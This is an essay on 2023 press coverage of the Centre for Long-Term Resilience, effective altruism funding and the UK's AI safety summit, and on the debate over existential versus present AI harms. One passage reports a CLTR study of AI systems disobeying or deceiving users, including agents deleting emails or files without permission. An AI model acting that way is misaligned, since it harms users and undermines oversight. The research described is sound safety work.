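# Press scrutiny of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and effective altruism's influence in Whitehall

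## CLTR, effective altruism and the British government's turn to AI safety in 2023

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, its term for threats that could do severe harm across the world. In 2023 reporters at several publications wrote that people and money linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with roots in Oxford, were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's policy on artificial intelligence. CLTR appeared in some of that coverage, but less often than the government's own advisers. Critics also said that ministers who dwelt on the chance of AI destroying humanity were neglecting the damage it already does. Both disputes concern events in Whitehall, as the British central government and its civil service are known, between March and November 2023.

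### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The name also covers the network of donors and organisations around it. EA took shape in Oxford around 2010, as the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill urged people to give a fixed share of their income to the charities that would achieve most with it. Effective altruists commonly choose between causes by asking how much a problem matters, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would help solve it. The second question strongly steers them towards problems that governments have mostly left alone.

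Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that choices made this century could affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Sceptics tend to dispute the last claim, because nobody has a good record of predicting effects so far ahead. Someone who accepts the whole argument has a strong reason to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. But someone who cares only about people alive now can also want protection from an engineered pandemic, so a government's interest in preventing catastrophe is weak evidence that it is longtermist.

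Not every effective altruist is a longtermist. *May 2021* (2021), a payout report from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which exists to build up the movement, says the fund's managers tried to balance different worldviews. In that round they funded a doctoral thesis on longtermism, but also research into climate charities and a group that persuades professional athletes to donate.

The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 brought all this to a much wider public. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known effective altruists. He had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and in less than a year his FTX Future Fund had promised well over $100 million to longtermist projects, including AI safety. American prosecutors charged him with fraud that December, and a New York jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, the second day of Sunak's AI summit. Bankman-Fried had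 also been among the largest donors in the 2022 American midterm elections, so reporters had an obvious reason to ask who else the movement was paying and what its donors wanted from politics. The bankruptcy changed how reporters read lists of grants, though it was no evidence either way on the dangers of AI.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR started out as Alpenglow, and its legal entity still has that name. Endole's company data page, *Alpenglow Group Limited*, dates the company to 11 November 2019. The Companies House entry, also titled *Alpenglow Group Limited*, lists Angus Mercer as a director from that day and Sophie Dannreuther from December 2020. The organisation was using its present name by the spring of 2021.

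Both founders had been civil servants. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had run external affairs at the Department for International Development and written speeches and policy advice in its secretary of state's office, according to his profile at CSER, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. According to her CSER profile, she also co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that used data and evidence to help civil servants get the most impact from their careers, a common concern among effective altruists.

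The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page describes CLTR as independent and non-partisan and lists several sources of inspiration: academic work on catastrophic risk, private-sector risk management, civil service reform, social justice, and "some of the ideas of effective altruism", in particular the search for important, neglected and tractable problems. An early backer, the EA Infrastructure Fund, put the connection more strongly. Its managers described CLTR's aim as bringing policymakers together with researchers on the long-run future. A comment written on the fund's behalf in the discussion of *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) defended the CLTR grant on the ground that it made policymakers more likely "to use EA principles when making decisions". The comment was meant to explain why the grant fitted the fund's remit, and it may reflect the funder's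 hopes more than what Mercer and Dannreuther told officials, but it shows that at least one backer saw the think tank as a way to carry the movement's thinking into government.

CLTR works on AI, biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, whether natural, leaked or engineered) and how government manages risk. Older versions of the EA Forum's entry on the group list climate change instead of risk management, and the EA Infrastructure Fund noted that it had also looked a little at overseas development and animal welfare.

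*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), published in June 2021, was the fullest early statement of CLTR's programme. It defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, and included two classes of disaster under the term. Global catastrophic risks would cause great loss of life across the world, with the death of a tenth of humanity or more as a rough scale. Existential risks would end humanity early or permanently destroy its potential for good. CLTR's term is therefore broader than "existential risk", the one its critics usually dispute. But the report was also open about existential risk, and repeated Ord's estimate, from an earlier book, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

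The recommendations were mostly modest and bureaucratic. On AI, Ord and colleagues wanted £600,000 a year for tracking progress and £1.5 million a year for a scheme to bring technical experts into government, modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in congressional offices. They wanted ministers to keep AI out of the command systems for nuclear weapons. They also asked for a government chief risk officer, a team to test official plans by attacking them, and screening of all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. The largest annual sum in their summary was £35 million, for free computing power for socially beneficial uses and safety research. They wrote that AI poses extreme risk in two ways: through a future human-level system with the wrong objectives, and through the widespread deployment of capabilities that already existed. They applied the neglectedness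 test and left out climate change and nuclear security, which policymakers already gave more attention.

CLTR does much of its work directly for officials. In spring 2024, its *Our Work* page listed workshops, briefings and reports for the British government. Its staff also publish proposals and respond to parliamentary inquiries, including one on the governance of AI in November 2022. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry also lists "red-teaming", which means looking for weak points in a policy before it goes ahead, and arranging for experts to take up placements inside government. Placements are the method most open to questions about influence, because an expert inside government may help draft a policy, while someone writing a briefing paper can only argue for it. They are also an ordinary way for a civil service to make up for a shortage of specialists.

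CLTR was small when reporters began scrutinising it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, put its staff at nine in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile published in August 2023 to recommend the group to donors. The profile credited CLTR with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and a longer time horizon in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified ranking of dangers. Although the profile was bound to present CLTR's record favourably, these three contributions did not include Sunak's summit or his AI taskforce.

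### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

At the start of 2023 the government's thinking on AI was mostly about growth and light regulation. On 29 March ministers presented the UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, equality and finance, would apply the principles in their own fields, and there would be no dedicated AI regulator. The regulators would have no new legal duty to apply the principles at first, but ministers expected to add one later. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses".

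The white paper's executive summary lists dangers that AI's critics had been describing for years: harm to physical and mental health, loss of privacy, damage to human rights, bias and discrimination. Neither the summary nor the foreword mentions extinction or loss of control. Ministers also chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which works reasonably well for a program that sifts job applications but less well for a general model that can be used for almost any purpose.

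In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on such general models, aimed as much at building British technological capability as at safety. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. According to the joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they met to discuss "safe and responsible" development and the right approach to governance, and the risks they discussed ranged from disinformation to existential threats. Six days later the same three executives and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

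Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety in early June, during a visit to Washington. Founders Pledge recounted that he confirmed, after talks with President Joe Biden, that Britain would host it that autumn. He also wanted the country to become the "home of global AI safety regulation", although a white paper had just put off legislation.

Two men from the technology business did much of the work that followed. One of them, Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor in AI companies, became chair of the taskforce in June. He had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slower race towards what he called God-like AI. He later recalled in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report that the science department had just one AI researcher when he arrived. His job was to build a technical team, and he recruited from universities and from the companies whose models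 the team would examine. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the event, quotes him describing the taskforce as "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the prime minister to evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

Matt Clifford's work was diplomatic. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people before they have a company, and chaired the government's new agency for high-risk research. That summer he became the prime minister's representative for the summit, together with Jonathan Black, a senior official with a background in diplomacy. They had to persuade governments and companies to attend, and to agree on an agenda with them. Neither Hogarth nor Clifford came from CLTR, but the think tank did have access to the preparations. TIME reported in a 2023 profile of Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy,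 that she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy.

The appointment of Jade Leung, a researcher who joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023, links the two organisations more directly. She had contributed to *Future Proof*, and Companies House lists her on the board of CLTR, under its legal name of Alpenglow Group Limited, from March 2020 to December 2022. She left that board ten months before she entered government, and her work at OpenAI would be reason enough to hire her. The taskforce also resembles the scheme for technical experts that CLTR proposed in 2021, though the taskforce had a far larger budget. Such resemblances are easy to find in hindsight, and many others had been telling Whitehall that it lacked people who understood AI.

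By late October the government had decided what the summit would cover. The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. At the time that meant mainly the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper left out powerful but narrow systems, and many of the automated decisions that worried the critics came from software far less advanced than frontier models.

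In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of it altogether. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction, then told listeners that this was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. His answer was "not to rush to regulate". Britain would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, responded the same day in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023). He gave the prime minister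 credit for trying to lead, but noted that others had attacked the summit for its narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks".

About 150 representatives met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Hogarth counted 28 countries, including China and the United States, behind the Bletchley Declaration, a joint acknowledgement that AI poses significant risks, in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. None of these commitments was legally binding. Sunak and Donelan then turned the taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute, which had 23 technical researchers by February 2024.

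In November, as in March, ministers planned no new AI law for the time being and no new regulator. But their focus had changed, along with the people and money behind it. In March they were asking how existing regulators should handle AI in hiring, medicine or insurance. Eight months later the prime minister was speaking in public about losing control of superintelligent machines, and the state had its own laboratory to test the most advanced models. Much else had happened in those months, including the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, lobbying by AI companies and the arrival of new advisers, and the order of events does not show which of these influenced Sunak.

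## What the press reported, and where CLTR appears

Taken together, the 2023 reports make a serious charge. A few very rich donors had paid for university centres that study catastrophe, think tanks that brief officials about it, and people who organise like-minded civil servants. The science department had only one AI researcher, so Sunak's ministers had little means of checking what outsiders told them. Many of the outsiders they turned to knew one another, drew on the same funds and took the same view of the danger. That can be a problem in a democracy even if nobody breaks a rule. But reporters covered different parts of the network, and no single article makes the whole case. The reporter who dealt most directly with CLTR was writing mostly about something other than AI.

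### Novara Media and the "revolving door"

Novara Media, a left-wing news site, published that article on 7 April 2023, nine days after the white paper and two months before Sunak announced his summit. In *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, Tiratelli (2023) argued that EA was gaining a foothold in Britain, as it already had in the Democratic party, but more quietly. Matteo Tiratelli, who teaches sociology at University College London, disclosed that he had followed the movement's advice on giving since 2014. He complained that effective altruists kept ending up with "neoliberal policy solutions". His main example was housing, where they had praised a group that wants to loosen the rules on building.

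An anonymous source in the Cabinet Office told Tiratelli that the movement's research centres had built a "revolving door" between themselves and the civil service. Tiratelli gave two organisations as examples. The first, Impactful Government Careers, offered mentoring and was run by an official who had taken time out from the civil service, with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tiratelli connected it with several informal networks of officials interested in longtermism. The second was CLTR, which he introduced as a think tank set up by two former civil servants.

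This is accurate about who had worked where, and he could have gone further. Before joining the government, Mercer sat on the senior management team of a London public affairs consultancy, according to CSER, so he had seen lobbying from both sides. The network that Dannreuther co-founded as an official had much the same purpose as Impactful Government Careers. Six months after the article, Jade Leung, a former CLTR director who had since worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce.

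But "revolving door" usually suggests that officials do favours for a future employer, or that former officials sell their access. Tiratelli gave no example of either, and he did not name a policy that CLTR had changed. He quoted only those two words from his source, and it is unclear whether the source was referring to CLTR or Tiratelli made that connection himself.

His other examples concern the wider network. The all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal club of MPs and peers with no formal power, had received £242,000 from donors including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tiratelli ranked it among the twenty richest groups of its kind. He did not mention that it also overlapped with CLTR. Sam Hilton, who helped to coordinate the group, is one of the eleven authors CSER lists for *Future Proof*.

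Labour for the Long Term, a new organisation, is a more doubtful case. It had given £30,000 to Wes Streeting, then the shadow health secretary, to pay for a policy adviser. It told Tiratelli that it did not campaign for longtermism and was not aligned with longtermism or the effective altruism movement. It described its donors only as Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity. Without their names, outsiders cannot check his suspicion or the group's denial. His evidence on prime ministers was weaker still, only a rumour that Boris Johnson had read one of the movement's books while in office.

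Novara Media corrected the article on 20 April. The first version had claimed that several of the movement's leaders had known for years about Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, but *Time* had reported that they had heard warnings about unethical and negligent behaviour, not about fraud specifically. It had also claimed that Bankman-Fried had told the news site Vox that EA was a cover for the fraud, when he had only called his talk of ethics "mostly a front". These were bad mistakes in an article about a movement's honesty, but neither concerned CLTR, and Novara left the passage about the think tank unchanged.

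### CLTR's money

In the same passage, Tiratelli claimed that CLTR had received over £2 million a year, a substantial share of it from Tallinn and from Sam Harris, an American author and podcaster. He compared this with the £2.7 million raised in 2021 by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a much better-known left-wing think tank that has been part of British politics for decades.

The EA Forum has a list of early gifts, compiled from funders' announcements and CLTR's annual report for 2022. For the later period there is a better source, Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024), which is the grant page of the foundation that Moskovitz mainly funds. (The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

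| Funder | Amount | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Tallinn | over $2.8 million | three rounds, to June 2022 | EA Forum |
| A private foundation that the list does not name | over £1 million | in the 2022 annual report | EA Forum |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | May 2021 | EA Forum |
| Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | in the 2022 annual report | EA Forum |
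| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching money | August 2024 | Open Philanthropy |

At about $1.30 to the pound, the first four gifts come to roughly £3.3 million. That averages about £1.3 million a year over the two and a half years between CLTR's registration as a company and June 2022, well below Tiratelli's figure. However, nearly all the dated money came in rounds labelled 2021 and 2022, so CLTR could easily have taken in more than £2 million in one of those years. The list may also be incomplete. Most likely, Tiratelli or his source mistook one good year for the normal rate. CLTR had nine staff in August 2023, and a group that size would have had trouble spending £2 million a year, though it could have received that much and saved some.

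His claim about Tallinn was better supported, since Tallinn's fund supplied around two-thirds of the listed money. Harris does not appear on the list. Company data does not settle the matter either. Endole, a commercial data site, puts the turnover of CLTR's legal entity below £1 million, but this looks like an automatic size band and is hard to reconcile with a grant worth £1.3 million a year.

Open Philanthropy made its grant nine months after the Bletchley summit, so the money cannot help explain anything Sunak did in 2023. It does make CLTR more dependent on one donor. If other funders gave enough to claim all the matching money, Open Philanthropy would be paying £7 million out of £10 million. CLTR announced the grant on 10 October 2024 and again called itself independent, in a text that the Longterm Wiki has copied. The grant is for general support, so CLTR chooses its own projects.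 But a funder in this position has little need to give instructions, because it can choose a group that already agrees with it and whose staff know when the money runs out.

CLTR was open about the grant, and two of its early backers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, had also published theirs. The other two early gifts are on the list because CLTR's annual report mentioned them, but the donor of the larger one, over £1 million, is not named, which is a real gap. Even so, CLTR's funding is easier to trace than Labour for the Long Term's, and critics cannot fairly say that the money from Tallinn's fund or Open Philanthropy was hidden.

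### Politico, The Citizens and the taskforce

The best-known version of the story is Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", which Politico published on 14 September 2023. By then Sunak had announced his summit and Ian Hogarth had spent three months building the taskforce, so there was a policy the network could have influenced. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is highly critical of the AI industry, later cited the article to support its view that existential risk had often overshadowed the harm companies were already doing. Other journalists drew on its reporting about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under control and that became one of the taskforce's partners. These later writers do not connect Clarke's article with CLTR, so their work does not show whether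 the think tank was part of her story.

The most detailed allegations came in October from The Citizens, a non-profit newsroom that works on democracy, data and disinformation. Its dossier on the taskforce blamed the summit's agenda on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". A shorter version, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, appeared on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Neither version names CLTR. Both concentrate on Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford.

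Christiano has the most connections to EA of the four. He co-founded ARC and, until 2021, ran a language model alignment team at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later became an adviser to ARC. Byline Times added that Christiano sat on the board of Ought, a research non-profit that had received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund.

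The Citizens could cite Open Philanthropy's own grant page for the awkward detail about the shared house, because the foundation had disclosed its relationships with OpenAI there. None of the other details were leaked either, so the facts are solid, and they show how small this world was. Whether they amount to a conflict of interest for the British government is a separate question. It mattered whether Christiano still had a financial stake in OpenAI, because the taskforce was about to examine the company's models. Reporters asked the science department about this, but it did not answer.

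The case against Krueger, an academic who had studied under Bengio, rests on grants. The Citizens listed five, worth $2.34 million in total: two from Open Philanthropy, and one each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund. Krueger had also worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, which makes it sound like income. Grants to academics normally pay for students, staff and computing, and The Citizens had called the money only "funding" in its dossier. Still, whoever receives the money, a researcher whose laboratory depends on a handful of like-minded donors has a reason not to upset them. The dossier's closest link to CLTR is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Krueger $880,000 and was also the think tank's largest early backer.

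The allegations about Bengio and Clifford mainly concern their ties to technology companies. Google had given Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, $10 million in three instalments from 2016. He had also co-founded Element AI and stayed on as an adviser to the American software firm that bought it. That firm sold services to several British government departments. His only EA link in the dossier is a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila that Krueger had helped arrange. Clifford has no EA link in either version. The complaint about him was that two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his firm, and that he chaired a research agency conceived by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former adviser.

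The dossier is therefore weaker as a case about EA than its framing suggests. Half of its subjects have little or no connection with the movement, and the case against them would be much the same without it. The Citizens treated the companies and the philanthropists as one interest. Their interests do overlap, since Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and both wanted government to pay attention to advanced models. But evidence that Google paid for a laboratory in Montreal does not show that longtermists were writing British policy.

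The dossier's best point is about disclosure. Ministers had told the public how Hogarth, as chair, would handle his business interests. For everyone else, the taskforce promised only, in its first progress report, that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, the department did not reply. It could have answered most of the questions in the dossier by publishing a register of members' interests.

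By the end of the year the charge had spread beyond the left. On 28 December the libertarian magazine Spiked (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It blamed "esoteric fringe ideologies", including EA and longtermism, and the Silicon Valley billionaires who had paid to make them respectable. The article adds little evidence for the charge, but it shows that critics with politics as different as Spiked's and Novara Media's could share a dislike of the movement.

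### What the funders and their defenders replied

Open Philanthropy gave its clearest public answer to such charges two years later, in a dispute about the United States. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Donald Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported for Fortune that Sacks had relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. The article does not mention CLTR.

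A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. The spokesperson said the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that Open Philanthropy hates technology, but it does much less to answer the worry about influence. The foundation did not dispute its size, and a sincere, moderate and non-partisan donor can still have unelected influence over which experts a government hears.

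Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a better argument in the same article. He said the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made out, and that it was no argument against an idea that some wealthy people supported it. Knowing who paid for a briefing on AI indeed does not tell a minister whether the briefing is true. But a minister who hears the same warning from five organisations should want to know if one donor funds them all, because then their warnings are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

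Some members of the movement took the criticism more seriously than its spokespeople did. Politico had also reported from Washington that a group that had received money from Open Philanthropy had placed fellows in government offices, similar to the placements CLTR helps to arrange. On the movement's online forum, several users complained that Politico had a history of unfair coverage and held critics of EA to a lower standard than its defenders. Others thought reporters were entitled to ask about Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties to AI companies. One called its influence on Congress a plain fact and told fellow members to stop complaining and explain themselves better to the public. These users were commenting on American stories and did not speak for Open Philanthropy or CLTR.

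### CLTR in the press since 2025

Reporters still ask who influences the government on AI, but they now focus on AI companies. In April 2026 the New Statesman (2026) traced the Labour government's enthusiasm for AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, where the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Hassabis as his guest. The magazine also reported that Hassabis had briefed Sunak, then prime minister, in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Sunak therefore heard about that danger directly from the head of a leading AI company and did not need a think tank to raise it.

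Clifford was criticised again in September 2026, when he left for Anthropic. openDemocracy treated the move as proof that Britain's talk of technological sovereignty was hollow, and mocked the British technology figures who had congratulated him. The Citizens had asked in 2023 whether he was too close to the AI companies. That question now looks more justified, but a job he took three years later is poor evidence of his motives at Bletchley Park.

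Reporters now quote CLTR as a source. On 27 March 2026 it published a study of AI systems that disobey or deceive their users. Its researchers went through about 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems. They found nearly 700 cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. In some cases an AI agent had deleted emails or files without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that CLTR had found such behaviour to be widespread, although the figures amount to about four cases per thousand transcripts. It described CLTR only as "a U.K.-based think tank".

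Common Dreams, an American site whose progressive readers might be expected to share Novara Media's suspicions, also led with the findings and described CLTR as a research group backed by the British government. The backing came from the AI Security Institute, formerly the taskforce that The Citizens had investigated. In 2023 reporters were asking whether private donors had bought access to Whitehall, and by 2026 part of Whitehall was paying CLTR for research. That funding is a sign of official trust, but it also gives CLTR a reason to stay on good terms with a body whose work it may need to criticise.

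## Whether existential risk crowded out present harms: the critics and CLTR

Many of Sunak's critics in 2023 were trade unions, human rights groups and researchers who had spent years documenting what automated systems do to people. They cared little about who had funded whom. They argued that the government's attention to existential risk had crowded out present harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair automated decisions. Whether they were right did not depend on how donors and advisers had behaved, or on whether effective altruists had as much influence as Tiratelli and The Citizens suspected.

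### The critics' argument

Different critics stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Ministers and officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a summit has only so many seats.
2. The government built its summit around frontier AI, so the dangers of the most advanced models, and the people who build or study them, took up most of the room.
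3. Companies gain from this, because questions about what a future system might do draw scrutiny away from what their products do now.
4. People whom AI already harms therefore get less protection than they otherwise would.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) cannot easily deny that policymakers' attention is scarce, because it explains its own origins by saying that immediate political issues constantly drew them away from long-term challenges.

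The summit was also fairly clearly framed around frontier AI, so a simple program that scores benefit claims fell outside its subject, however much damage it did.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals put the complaint to Sunak in an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American and European trade union confederations among the signatories. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event", preoccupied with speculation about frontier models, and complained that the companies behind those models were trying to influence how governments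 would regulate them. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, who might be fired because of an algorithm or refused a loan because of their postcode. They also objected to biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

The signatories told Sunak that dealing with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for some measures, such as giving regulators technical staff and the power to demand documents from companies, but less so for others. Enforcing discrimination law in hiring would do little to stop somebody from using a model to design a pathogen.

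Abby Burke wrote in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens "to error and bias on a massive scale". If she was right, the focus on existential risk suited the government as well as the companies, because ministers who talked about superintelligence didn't have to answer for benefits algorithms used elsewhere in government.

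The complaint about seats needs some qualification, because the UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes not only CLTR but also AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect people, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group known for exposing bias in AI. AI Now had also signed the letter. But a handful of invitations does not refute the signatories' description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", or give critics control over the agenda. Kate Bell of the TUC also said that unions had been denied proper representation.

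The AI Now Institute later argued that the focus on existential risk had drawn governments closer to AI companies. Most safety work was voluntary and led by industry, and firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, helped set the standards of the British and American safety institutes. AI Now also recalled a speech that Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that existential threats were profound, but also spoke of threats "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential".

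### The arithmetic of longtermism

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has taken the argument furthest. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) allowed that work on today's systems and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argued that in practice longtermists' way of counting always favours the future.

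They had in mind expected value, a method that multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which a good public health programme might match. If a trillion people who could live later count too, it saves about a million. Assuming a longer or more populous future raises the figure further, so hardly any reform of hiring software or benefit decisions can compete.

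Loi and colleagues objected that the probabilities come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so they are nothing like the odds on a coin toss. They also objected that the sums leave out rights, which on many moral views cannot simply be outweighed by a benefit to somebody else. And they argued that longtermists may be getting the future wrong on their own terms, because violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. They suspected that longtermists neglect this path because it is hard to model, but accepted that somebody would need to do the empirical work to show it.

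I think this is a strong objection to a strict kind of longtermism, but it does not transfer easily to Whitehall.

If the one-in-six odds that *Future Proof* repeated are right, people alive today have enough reason to worry without counting future generations. The estimate may be far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence, not about how to weigh future lives. Sunak called loss of control unlikely. Loi and colleagues were mainly criticising philosophers such as William MacAskill and funders such as Open Philanthropy.

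### Motives and effects

The claim that companies gain from talk of extinction leads easily to the claim that they encourage it for that reason. As Loi and colleagues described the incentive, a company loses nothing by worrying in public, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control, and if it does not, nobody will be around to care about profits.

AI Now's own evidence complicates this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers document and review the safety of a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it. AI Now took this as a sign that the companies' enthusiasm for regulation had been superficial. That is a fair reading, although a company's leaders can sincerely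 fear a technology and still oppose a particular bill.

But the fight over SB 1047 also shows that concern about extreme risks can threaten a company's business once legislators write it into legislation. The companies at Bletchley Park faced only voluntary commitments, which probably suited them more than the focus on extreme risks did. Employers would have been just as comfortable at a summit on hiring algorithms that ended in voluntary pledges.

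The claim that existential risk crowded out present harms does not depend on anyone's motives, because the sincerity of an adviser or lobbyist does not determine how much of a minister's time they get. To support the claim, the critics need to show that the government would have done more for people AI was already harming if it had not taken up frontier AI. The open letter asserts this without trying to prove it, and evidence that OpenAI behaved badly in California does not prove it either.

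### What CLTR and its staff said

CLTR does not seem to have replied publicly to Novara Media, Politico or the other outlets that wrote about the network. Its staff set out their views in research, an interview and a joint statement, but none of these was a response to an article.

Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, had been thinking about the quarrel since before she joined. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that researchers put too much weight on the division between near-term and long-term problems, because the two labels run together four different things:

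- **Capabilities:** whether a problem comes from today's systems or from much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future.
- **Certainty:** how well anybody understands the problem.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, biased software is a current technology, but it might entrench inequality for generations. It does not clearly belong to either camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research in roughly this area, which they thought others had neglected.

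They also showed how the labels make people argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, had answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme helps in understanding the summit, because the government had selected problems by capability, which excluded the benefits algorithm even if its effects were severe, lasting and well understood. The scheme is less helpful to a minister who has limited time and must choose between problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone were advising researchers, who can work on different problems side by side, and they accepted that people would still disagree about whether to put the most extreme dangers or the best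 understood ones first.

In August 2023, ahead of the summit, CLTR published advice for ministers with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), which Whittlestone co-wrote, sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise.

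| Stage | Risks | An example they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Privacy, security flaws, environmental damage, dangerous capabilities and misalignment | Italy's investigation into how ChatGPT used personal data |
| Deployment and usage | Accidents, malicious use, errors that matter more in some settings than others | A model that looks for doubtful benefit claims |
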